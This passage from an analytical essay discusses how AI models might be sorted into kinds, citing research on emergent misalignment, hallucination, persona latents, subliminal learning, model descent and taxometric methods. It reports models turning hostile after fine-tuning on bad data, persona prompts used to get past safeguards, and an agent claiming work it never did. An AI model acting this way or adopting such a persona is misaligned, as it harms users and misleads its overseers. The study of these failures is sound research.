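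OpenAI researchers proposed such a change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, or *latents*, from a large stock. One latent was most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In the training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts written to get round the model's safeguards by giving the model another character to play. The researchers concluded that the latent represents a simulated character with consistent traits, and called it the "toxic persona" latent.

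This would explain why the failures occur together. Someone who knowingly gives a client insecure code might also give dangerous medical advice, and text about such people contains both. Fine-tuning a model on one of these behaviors could strengthen the whole character. The failures would then form a causal kind, even if a given model showed only some of them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four other models. Steering with a single latent made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misbehavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. However, training on bad examples strengthened several sorts of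 latent, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. "The toxic persona" may therefore be a convenient name for a group of changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether different training sets lead to the same change. Soligo and colleagues extracted directions for misalignment from models trained on different material. The cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception, using one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and another trained on bad medical advice. The medical model misbehaved less when its own direction was removed, but more when the code model's direction was removed. The paper also reports that misalignment dropped considerably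 when the form of the data changed from requests for advice to coding, or the reverse.

The name "emergent misalignment" was introduced for the surprising spread of a failure, and it may cover more than one cause. Even if models shared a direction, that would not fully settle whether they share a cause, because different components might produce the direction in different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* adds that overlapping components need not do the same job, and cites a study by Li and Subramani in which circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially.

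*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also raises a doubt about the behaviour. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on differences in response length. When the experimenters made the lengths similar and kept the content, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

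The steering results still stand, since response length would not explain why pushing an otherwise untouched model along one latent makes it hostile. The common cause is probably real in some models, but nobody has established how far it extends. Anyone who discovers that a model learned from bad medical advice has good reason to test it for hostility on other subjects, but less reason to expect that a remedy developed on a model trained on bad code will work on it.

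### Hallucination and its causes

Hallucination is a harder case because it is usually defined by the output alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues try to explain it by relating it to the simpler problem of telling valid statements from errors.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements a model might produce and *E* the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from *E*. We can use the model to take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it gets a share *m* of the items wrong, then the rate at which the model produces errors satisfies

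error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The second term is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The third, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining.

The argument covers the two kinds of mistake possible in the test. If the test counts an error as valid, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model will sometimes produce it. If the test counts valid statements as errors, the model has given them too little probability. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing probability goes to errors unless it goes to other valid statements.

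For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training text, so it can only learn the date by reading it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text.

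A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests for discouraging this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing can only help. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

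points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

Unlike the usual definition, this account predicts which facts a model will get wrong and what might make it stop guessing, but it doesn't identify a single mechanism. A model may fail to tell valid statements from errors because a fact is rare, the model is too crude to represent the pattern, the problem is computationally hard, the prompt is unlike anything in training, or the training text was wrong. Kalai and colleagues discuss all of these causes. A model that miscounts the letters in a word because it receives tokens instead of letters has a different problem from one that guesses a birthday. The inequality applies to both problems, just as a high temperature can come from influenza or sunstroke.

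The birthday argument also does little to explain why a model misreports a document in its prompt, which many people call hallucination too. The inequality concerns pretrained models, so it can't by itself explain why an assistant that could decline to answer doesn't. Bad incentives during training are one explanation, but they don't show what happens inside the model when it answers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has components that make it decline questions by default, and others that suppress those components when it recognises a name. If the model recognises the name but lacks the relevant fact, the refusal may still be suppressed, and the model makes something up. This mechanism explains some of the model's hallucinations and suggests further experiments, but there is no reason to think that miscounted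 letters arise in the same way.

### Two classifications modelled on medicine

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, a scheme for reporting cases of AI misbehaviour, argues that researchers should group failures by mechanism because failures with the same name can have different causes and need different remedies. One model may hallucinate because its training text contained errors, and another because its instructions press it to answer even when it is unsure. Jeong sorts 20 cases into five categories according to whether the problem lies in the weights, in the instructions and surroundings, or in a conflict between them.

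Jeong attributes the seven cases in the largest category to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. On this view, a model that never asks about unclear instructions and one that promises work it never does have both learned to seem competent.

Five of the seven cases come from a single agent's reports about itself. In one, the agent counted 312 instructions over 30 days, of which 76 were ambiguous. It asked about none of the 76 and got 54% of them right. If those figures are accurate, they describe a real failure. But the claim that reward training caused it rests on the agent's own explanation, and nobody changed the training to see whether the failure went away. Schulz and Scheuber's main worry about psychiatric studies of AI is that a language model may describe itself by extrapolating from its training text, and none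 of the 43 studies they audited ruled this out. The same worry applies here. People have written a great deal about how reward training makes models overconfident, so an agent could offer this explanation whether or not it was true.

The remedy doesn't help identify the cause either. Once the agent was explicitly told to ask for clarification, no work had to be redone over a ten-day trial. Jeong argues that new instructions can at best relieve a fault in the weights, so this success fits a fault in the instructions at least as well as one in the weights. Jeong also concedes that four of the conditions found in this agent might be parts of one behavioural profile.

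The classification does not always sort conditions by mechanism. Jeong says it separates conditions that look alike but have different causes, and gives the example of refusing to ask questions and refusing to depart from instructions. Yet both are in the category for reward training, though the second is also in another. A further category collects borderline cases and lessons about method, which share no mechanism.

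Only one case involves a controlled experiment that changed a single factor. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one to be aggressive and the other to defend carefully, cooperation fell to about 20%. The instructions clearly caused the change, but the experiment doesn't show what inside the model made it respond to "be aggressive" by betraying the other player.

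Jeong reports that instructions have less influence in more complex games, scoring their influence at 0.58 in Avalon, 0.35 in Codenames and 0.10 in chess. But the measured changes behind these scores were almost equal, at 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24, and the differences appear only after rescaling. Jeong warns that the scores give only a ranking, but for these three games even the ranking depends on how the measured changes are rescaled.

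A companion paper, Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026), does look inside models, using a set of "scans" that comb several existing techniques. In one experiment, the experimenters gave three small models and their instruction-tuned versions the prompt "The capital of France is", then disabled or altered parts of each model. Llama broke down when it lost one component in its first layer, and Qwen when it lost a different one, both before and after fine-tuning. These are findings about mechanisms, since removing a part changed the result. Jeong also claims that the scans can predict how fine-tuning will affect a model's robustness. But the three families showed three different patterns, and a rule fitted to them has to be tested on another family before we can call it a prediction.

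The paper also defines five syndromes, including one for deceptive models and one for sycophancy that grows into deception. None of the four case studies that use the scanner concerns these syndromes. Jeong acknowledges that the scanner cannot diagnose a model, that no systematic tool yet traces how instructions act on the weights, and that the criteria for the syndromes have been tried on only one case report. In that case, Jeong first classified the behaviour of a Mistral model as a disorder, but later decided it was only a trait that appeared under stress.

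Both papers propose mechanisms that experimenters could test. If reward training causes all seven failures in M-CARE's largest category, then a model with that training should differ in all seven from a copy without it. Similarly, new transcripts would change all the habits of the Leeds assistants together. Jeong plans to compare models before and after reward training, but so far only to find out why they cooperate in the game.

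## What defines a type of model: architecture, training or descent

Jeong plans to compare a model before and after reward training, which requires treating training as part of what makes a model the sort of model it is. People also sort models by architecture (transformers), by kind of training (reasoning models) and by descent (Llama models, which descend from a model that Meta released). Any of these might explain what the models in a class have in common, but it is possible to tell models apart almost perfectly without explaining anything about them.

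### Which model wrote it

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier to tell which model wrote a reply, using 10,000 replies per model, and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then made several altered versions of the replies and trained a new classifier on each.

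| Change to the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Another model translated them into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Another model paraphrased them | 91.4% |
| Punctuation removed and words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Everything removed except the formatting | 73.1% |
| Another model summarised them | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Much of the difference is in word choice. GPT-4o tends to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tends to use "according to" and "based on". But paraphrasing replaces many of those words and hardly lowers the score, so the models' responses must also differ in content.

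*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) seems to contradict this, since it found that classifiers often attribute a paraphrased text to the model that paraphrased it. Both results can be true, because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the paraphrases. A mark that identifies a model's original replies may fail once paraphrases are included, and taxonomists then need a new one, much as Plato's followers added "broad nails" to their definition of a human.

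A reader who knows that Claude wrote a text can expect the next text from the same model to have the same habits. This makes the class projectible, but its name doesn't explain the habits. Sun and colleagues point out that large language models share an architecture (the *transformer*), a training objective (predicting the next token) and much of their training text. These shared features can't explain why one model writes "certainly" more often than another, though the architecture and objective could still explain what the models have in common.

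### The problem that training sets

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that we can understand language models through the problem they are trained to solve. They compare models with birds. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and has to find them again, and it remembers places better than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds live could have guessed which had the better memory for places.

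They used similar reasoning to predict where language models would fail. By Bayes' rule, to find the likeliest output for a given input is to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If a task has exactly one right answer, the second factor shouldn't matter, because every wrong answer has a fit of zero. But a model's estimates are imperfect. If it rates the right answer as fitting ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, the wrong answer scores ten times higher overall.

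The best-known test uses *shift ciphers*, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with this shift when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2, which is no more complicated but about 60 times rarer on the internet. It decoded one message with the rarer shift as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it," when the right answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it."

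McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. Ladyman and Nefdt overstate this claim in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, where they say McCoy and colleagues argue that next-word prediction prevents models from doing tasks such as reversing lists. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

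The training objective partly serves as a real definition here, since people derived new traits from it and then found them. It allows less precise predictions than the definition of alpha-beta search, because it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. The result about rare ciphers may have little to do with next-word prediction. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions the rival theory that models do worse on tasks unlike those they met in training. A learner with almost any objective would do better on tasks it had practised. The comparison between probable and improbable answers is better evidence, because the cipher stays the same and only the answer changes.

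### Models with two objectives

Many newer models are trained on more than one objective. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results such as correct answers, and the model learns to write out a long series of steps before it answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can add an ability that pretraining didn't provide. The task was to tell whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. When long worked examples were scarce, transformers trained only to predict the next token failed on new strings, but improved rapidly with reinforcement learning.

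If the objective defines the type, a model with both kinds of training should show signs of both. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found roughly this in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did better than older models on most of the tasks they tested, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The model also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, though it got nearly all of both right.

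Tests on other reasoning models are less systematic. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested QwQ-32B on shift ciphers. With a shift of 3, the model encoded 20% of the English texts correctly and 4% of the nonsense ones. When the correct decoding was nonsense, it often rejected its own answer because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before settling on one. A preference for probable outputs would have this effect, but a person who decoded a message as "rakibo zlmqwe" might also suspect a mistake.

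On *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.86 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.91. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but gave R1 reasoning training, so neither architecture nor pretraining can explain the difference. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, got the best score, 45.14, ahead of the reasoning model o1 at 40.59. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Atbash, a rare cipher that reverses the alphabet. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, but not as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So we can expect reasoning training to improve a given model at such puzzles, but can't safely infer that a reasoning model will beat a different model without that training.

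All these scores are from older models. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) describes an informal test in which even the fast versions of current models could decode a message with a shift of 13. But the message was a sensible English sentence and 13 is the most common shift, so the test couldn't have revealed either effect that McCoy and colleagues predicted.

### Learning a fact in both directions

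Researchers can also test how much an objective matters by replacing it. A model that has learned from its training text that A is B often fails to produce A when asked what B is, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that left-to-right training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but doesn't directly reward it for predicting A after B.

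A *diffusion* language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so its training covers predicting both forward and backward. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces one called LLaDA and tests it alongside other models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model was given one line and had to supply the next or previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
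|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA does almost equally well in both directions, as the theory predicts. However, the gap between directions is small mainly because LLaDA is much worse than Qwen at supplying the next line. It beats Qwen on the previous line by only 4.4 points.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing only the training data, rather than the objective, can also overcome the reversal curse in ordinary autoregressive models. A model can therefore be trained with the left-to-right objective and not have this failure.

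Even when a new objective fixes the failure, a model that can use a fact in both directions may not have learned it as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside such models and found little sign that they had. The activations suggest that the models store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The models succeeded only if their training had explicitly required them to predict A as well as B.

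### The pressure and the system

These results fit Kelly's argument in *Beyond Pattern Matching* against defining language models by their training objective. The objective is the pressure that formed a system, not the system that resulted. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true of every river but doesn't explain why any of them carved the valley it did. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related mistake, the *redescription fallacy*. People commit it when they infer from a language model's pretraining on token prediction that it can only predict tokens.

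McCoy and colleagues need not disagree, since they don't expect the objective to explain everything about a model, just as the nutcracker's way of life doesn't explain how its memory works. The objective can still be a common cause of traits that many models share, which is enough for a causal kind. It isn't an essence, because the same objective can produce different mechanisms, as with the network trained to evaluate chess positions.

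Kelly proposes that language models are systems of *representational compression*. They keep the patterns in their training text but lose the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. Losing those links would explain why a model can produce a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist. Kelly offers the proposal as a candidate and says that no adequate theory exists yet. The proposal also doesn't specify which procedures a model uses to rebuild a text from the patterns, and the reversal experiments suggest that those procedures can vary.

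### Whether architecture matters to what a model learns

A definition by architecture at least describes the system itself, and some traits follow from the architecture before any training. Millière and Buckner note that mathematicians can prove that a transformer can't solve certain problems unless someone modifies it or changes how it produces its answers. Such proofs limit what a transformer can learn, but we can't use them to predict what it will learn within those limits.

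In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that architecture matters less as models improve, because different networks are converging on the same representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. They tested this on about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The best pairs of models scored about 0.16, so between one and two of the ten neighbours were the same on average. Chance would give about 0.01, and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 showed strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

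Later results differ on how far the convergence goes. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to translate one model's representations of text into another's without showing it the same text in both. It worked well even between models with different architectures, which would be hard to explain if their representations had no structure in common, but all of these were models of text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some of the usual measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After a correction for this, the similarity in overall structure mostly vanished, though the models still tended to place the same items close together.

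*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of text and pictures with millions of items instead of a thousand, and agreement dropped sharply. Some drop is unsurprising, since the ten nearest items are less likely to match when there are millions of candidates. The remaining agreement was also coarse, which is more damaging. For example, two models might both place dogs near other dogs but differ in which dogs they place closest together.

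If models' representations converged completely, knowing a model's architecture would tell us nothing about how it represents dogs. But architecture would still explain other things, such as how computation grows with the length of a text. In a standard transformer, every token can draw on every earlier token, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation needed to relate the tokens. A recurrent network carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. An engineer choosing hardware would therefore have good reason to classify the two types separately, while a psychologist studying their concepts might group them together.

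Convergence would also suggest a wider kind of networks that have learned enough about the same world, which would be the common cause of what they share. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives one reason to expect such a kind, since it shows that observers who make the same predictions must share any concept that is a natural latent. But models in this kind could still behave very differently. Sun and colleagues could identify a model from a single reply, and two models may represent the same things as similar but produce different text about them.

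### Family trees

Biologists often define groups of organisms by ancestry. On this view, birds and crocodiles belong in the same group because they share an ancestor, and an animal on another planet that looked exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger. Ancestry also explains shared traits, because offspring inherit genes.

Descent among AI models is more literal. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with an exact copy of its weights and usually changes them only slightly. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The lists contained nothing about animals, but the copy then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the second model came from a different family, it generally didn't pick up the preference.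 So knowing a model's ancestry can help predict how it will respond to new training, which would be hard to guess from its replies.

Companies don't always disclose which model they started from, so researchers have tried to work out ancestry from outputs. In *PhyloLM* (2024), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri borrow a method from genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as variants of that gene. If two models produce continuation *a* with probabilities P₁(*a*) and P₂(*a*), their similarity on that prompt is

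S = Σ P₁(*a*)P₂(*a*) / √( Σ P₁(*a*)² × Σ P₂(*a*)² ),

and the distance between them is −ln S. Suppose a prompt has two possible continuations. One model produces them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another with 0.6 and 0.4. S is then 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. If a third model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, its distance from the first is 1.06. Yax and colleagues added up such figures over many prompts for 111 open models and 45 closed ones. A standard algorithm then turned the distances into trees that largely matched the known families.

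But the method measures resemblance, and models can resemble each other for reasons other than descent. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model, from different companies, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterwards, where guessing would score 50%. A tree based on their outputs might well make them siblings. In another test, they left Grok out of the training set and had the classifier attribute Grok's replies to one of the remaining models. It chose ChatGPT for 82.8% of them. That might be a sign that Grok learned from text by ChatGPT, but the classifier had no option to answer "none of these".

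Public records avoid some of this guesswork. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and often state which model they started from. Models in the same family had more traits in common than models from different families. Oddly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. This wouldn't happen if small random changes built up independently in each. Laufer and colleagues explain that the changes are fast and go in particular directions. If most people who adapt a multilingual model want it only for English, for instance, its offspring will all lose the other languages. The siblings are then alike partly because their developers wanted the same things. (The traits came from the models' descriptions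 and labels, such as licence and language, so the study doesn't show that siblings behave alike.)

A family tree also assumes that each model has one parent. Developers can *merge* two models by averaging their weights, which gives the result two parents. Most merged models still belong to a single larger family, because merging usually works only if both parents descend from the same original model.

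*Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, which can belong to a different family. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, to teach smaller dense models based on Qwen and Llama to reason. A distilled Llama gets its architecture and most of its knowledge from Meta's model, but its way of working through a problem from DeepSeek's. The classifiers can detect this inheritance too. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on replies by Llama and another on replies by Gemma, a classifier told them apart 98.9% of the time, although both copies started with the same weights.

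Descent explains a good deal about AI models, but a model may belong to several lines of descent at once, each of which explains different traits. For a distilled model, the source of its weights probably matters more in predicting whether it will pick up a preference from lists of numbers, while its teacher matters more in predicting how it will set out a proof. Biologists have a similar problem with bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated bacteria as well as to their offspring. They can still trace the history of each gene, even where no single tree fits all the genes.

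### Oracles, genies and simulators

People also proposed types of AI before any systems of those types existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four types, or "castes", of very advanced system. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own initiative in pursuit of broad, long-term aims. A *tool* is more like ordinary software and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Bostrom used these types to compare dangers and safeguards, and the comparison depended little on how the systems worked inside.

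In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous author janus argued that pretrained large language models such as GPT-3 fit none of these earlier types. An oracle would answer a question about the capital of France, but a pretrained model may follow it with a question about the capital of Spain, because lists of questions are common on the internet. A genie would obey a command, but a pretrained model may continue the command as if it were the first line of a story. Unlike a sovereign, the model doesn't seem to pursue any aim from one text to the next. Yet it isn't quite a tool, because it can write the part of a character who has goals and plans.

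janus proposed calling such a model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. The model is related to its characters roughly as the laws of physics are to the objects that obey them. The same laws govern a saint and a murderer, and nobody can discover what the laws "want" by interviewing either.

This distinction has been useful for explaining why one set of weights can sound helpful in one conversation and villainous in the next, and it fits the finding that a "toxic persona" latent can spread misbehaviour across unrelated subjects. But janus inferred the type largely from the training objective, so Kelly's complaint about gravity and rivers applies. A model trained to predict text need not do so by simulating whoever wrote it.

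In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a web page that lists scrambled codes, each followed by the password that produced it. The person who made the list only had to scramble the passwords, which is easy. A model predicting the page from left to right would have to work out each password from its code, which may be practically impossible. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities that its author lacked.

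Post-training raises another difficulty. A modern assistant answers the question about France and stops, so it looks much more like an oracle than GPT-3 did. A model that learned mostly from sample conversations may still be a simulator that post-training has taught to play one character, the assistant, nearly all the time. This is less clear for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, whether or not any character in the training text would have behaved that way.

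Bostrom's types have lasted better as names for jobs than as names for kinds of model. An assistant acts as an oracle when it answers a question about trains, and as a genie when the user then tells it to book one. Bostrom saw that one type could stand in for another, since a person can ask an oracle for the easiest way to get something done and then follow the instructions. A developer can also turn an oracle into a genie by connecting it to a booking site. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it remains the same type of model.

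## Whether AI systems form groups or differ by degree

A developer can give an assistant varying degrees of access to a booking site. She can let it search for trains but not buy tickets, buy only tickets under £50, or spend without a limit. If AI systems differ only in such small steps, sorting them into "assistants" and "agents" may be useful, but, like sorting people into short and tall, it doesn't identify kinds that a taxonomy could define.

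Gold is clearly separated from mercury because no element lies between gold, with 79 protons, and mercury, with 80. The Leeds and Cork assistants are also clearly separated, even though their habits overlap, because each assistant learned from one set of transcripts or the other. The three classes of information processing that Kagan and colleagues proposed were less clearly separated, since one of the boundaries between them was a matter of degree.

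### Profiles in place of types

Some people who study agents describe each system by a profile rather than a type. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung places systems along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and acting for reasons. On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so two systems often can't be ranked.

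*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Its autonomy scale adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper grades four systems as examples, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
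| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks only three of the six pairs among these four systems. It places Claude above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car above AlphaGo. It can't rank the car against Claude, because the car acts more independently but can do fewer sorts of task.

Two systems with the same grades may have little in common. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining the size of an agent's effects with the importance of its surroundings. An agent with small effects on physical objects therefore gets the same grade, 3, as one with substantial effects that works only through people. They describe these grades as rough heuristics. The grades also can't show whether agents fall into natural groups, because every system gets a whole number even if the systems vary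 smoothly.

Profiles don't rule out groups, however. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) also treat agents as points on dimensions that may be continuous, but they suggest that clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent. Latitude and longitude are continuous, for example, but most houses are clustered in towns. Four examples are far too few to tell whether AI systems cluster in this way.

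### Thresholds and gaps

Even if systems vary continuously, their behaviour may change abruptly. Water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. Dung proposes a similar threshold for agency. A robot that picks its movements at random may act on its own and knock things over, but it isn't an agent, because it lacks even minimal goal-directedness. Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps people predict, understand or control it. As with other such standards, someone still has to decide how much the attribution must help.

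Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that "phase shifts" may occur when developers add tools, reasoning or memory to a model. Memory is a plausible case, because an assistant that forgets everything at the end of each conversation can't pursue a goal for a week, however capable it is. But they haven't measured such a shift, and a smooth improvement can easily look like one. Suppose booking a journey takes 20 steps, all of which the assistant must get right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its bookings. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A tester who counted only completed bookings might conclude that the assistant had suddenly become competent.

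Systems can also form groups when no threshold separates them. If companies built only tiny models for phones and enormous ones for data centres, models would fall into two groups, but somebody could still build a medium-sized one. A taxonomist who finds a gap should therefore ask why it exists before expecting it to last.

### A test for hidden groups

The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out how to look for groups without knowing who belongs to them. In the 1960s he suspected that psychiatric outpatients included a distinct group, whom he called schizotypes, but no symptom identified them with certainty. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* (Meehl, 1965), he used the word *taxon* for a class that is not arbitrary, so whether it exists is an empirical question. Methods descended from his are called *taxometric*.

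A tester could use his method on the 2,000 chat assistants without knowing about the two call centres. Suppose that, on average, the Leeds assistants apologise two more times per conversation than the Cork ones, ask two more questions, and write longer replies. Suppose also that the three traits are unrelated within each group. The tester sorts all the assistants by reply length, divides them into slices, and calculates the *covariance* of apologies and questions in each slice. The covariance is the average of the two traits' product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when assistants that apologise more also tend to ask more questions.

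The formula is easy to derive if we count both traits from the Cork average, so that the Cork averages are 0 and the Leeds averages are *a* and *b*. If a share *p* of a slice comes from Leeds, the average product is *pab*, because the traits are unrelated within each group. The two averages are *pa* and *pb*, so their product is *p*²*ab*. The covariance is therefore

*pab* − *p*²*ab* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*.

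With *a* and *b* both equal to 2, the covariance rises and falls as the slices go from mostly Cork to mostly Leeds.

| Share of the slice from Leeds | Covariance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |

In a slice where nearly all the assistants come from Leeds, knowing that one apologises a lot does little to help predict how many questions it asks. In an evenly mixed slice, an assistant that apologises a lot probably comes from Leeds, and so probably asks more questions too.

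Suppose there were no groups, and politeness varied among assistants as height does among people. Apologies, questions and length would still rise together across the whole population. But politeness would vary by about the same amount within every thin slice, so the covariance would be roughly the same in each. Slicing can therefore help to show whether traits go together because of separate groups or differences of degree, which cannot be determined from the overall figures.

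*Taxometrics* (Ruscio, 2015) illustrates the peak with men and women. If we sort people by height and divide them into ten slices, the covariance between voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues is greatest in the slices near the middle, where the sexes are most evenly mixed. If only 10% are men, the peak moves to the ninth or tenth slice. But a continuum can produce a similar pattern when most scores are low and a few are very high, because the scores in the top slices are more spread out.

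To account for oddities in their data, researchers simulate two datasets that share them, one with groups and one without, and check which the real data resemble more. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* describes an index for this comparison that runs from 0 to 1. Values above 0.6 favour groups, values below 0.4 favour a continuum, and values from 0.4 to 0.6 are ambiguous.

Psychologists seem to have found groups too readily. Ruscio cites a review of 177 articles in which researchers had concluded that groups existed in 39% of their findings. After allowing for study quality, date and other factors, the reviewers estimated the true figure at 14%.

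### How many abilities the tests measure

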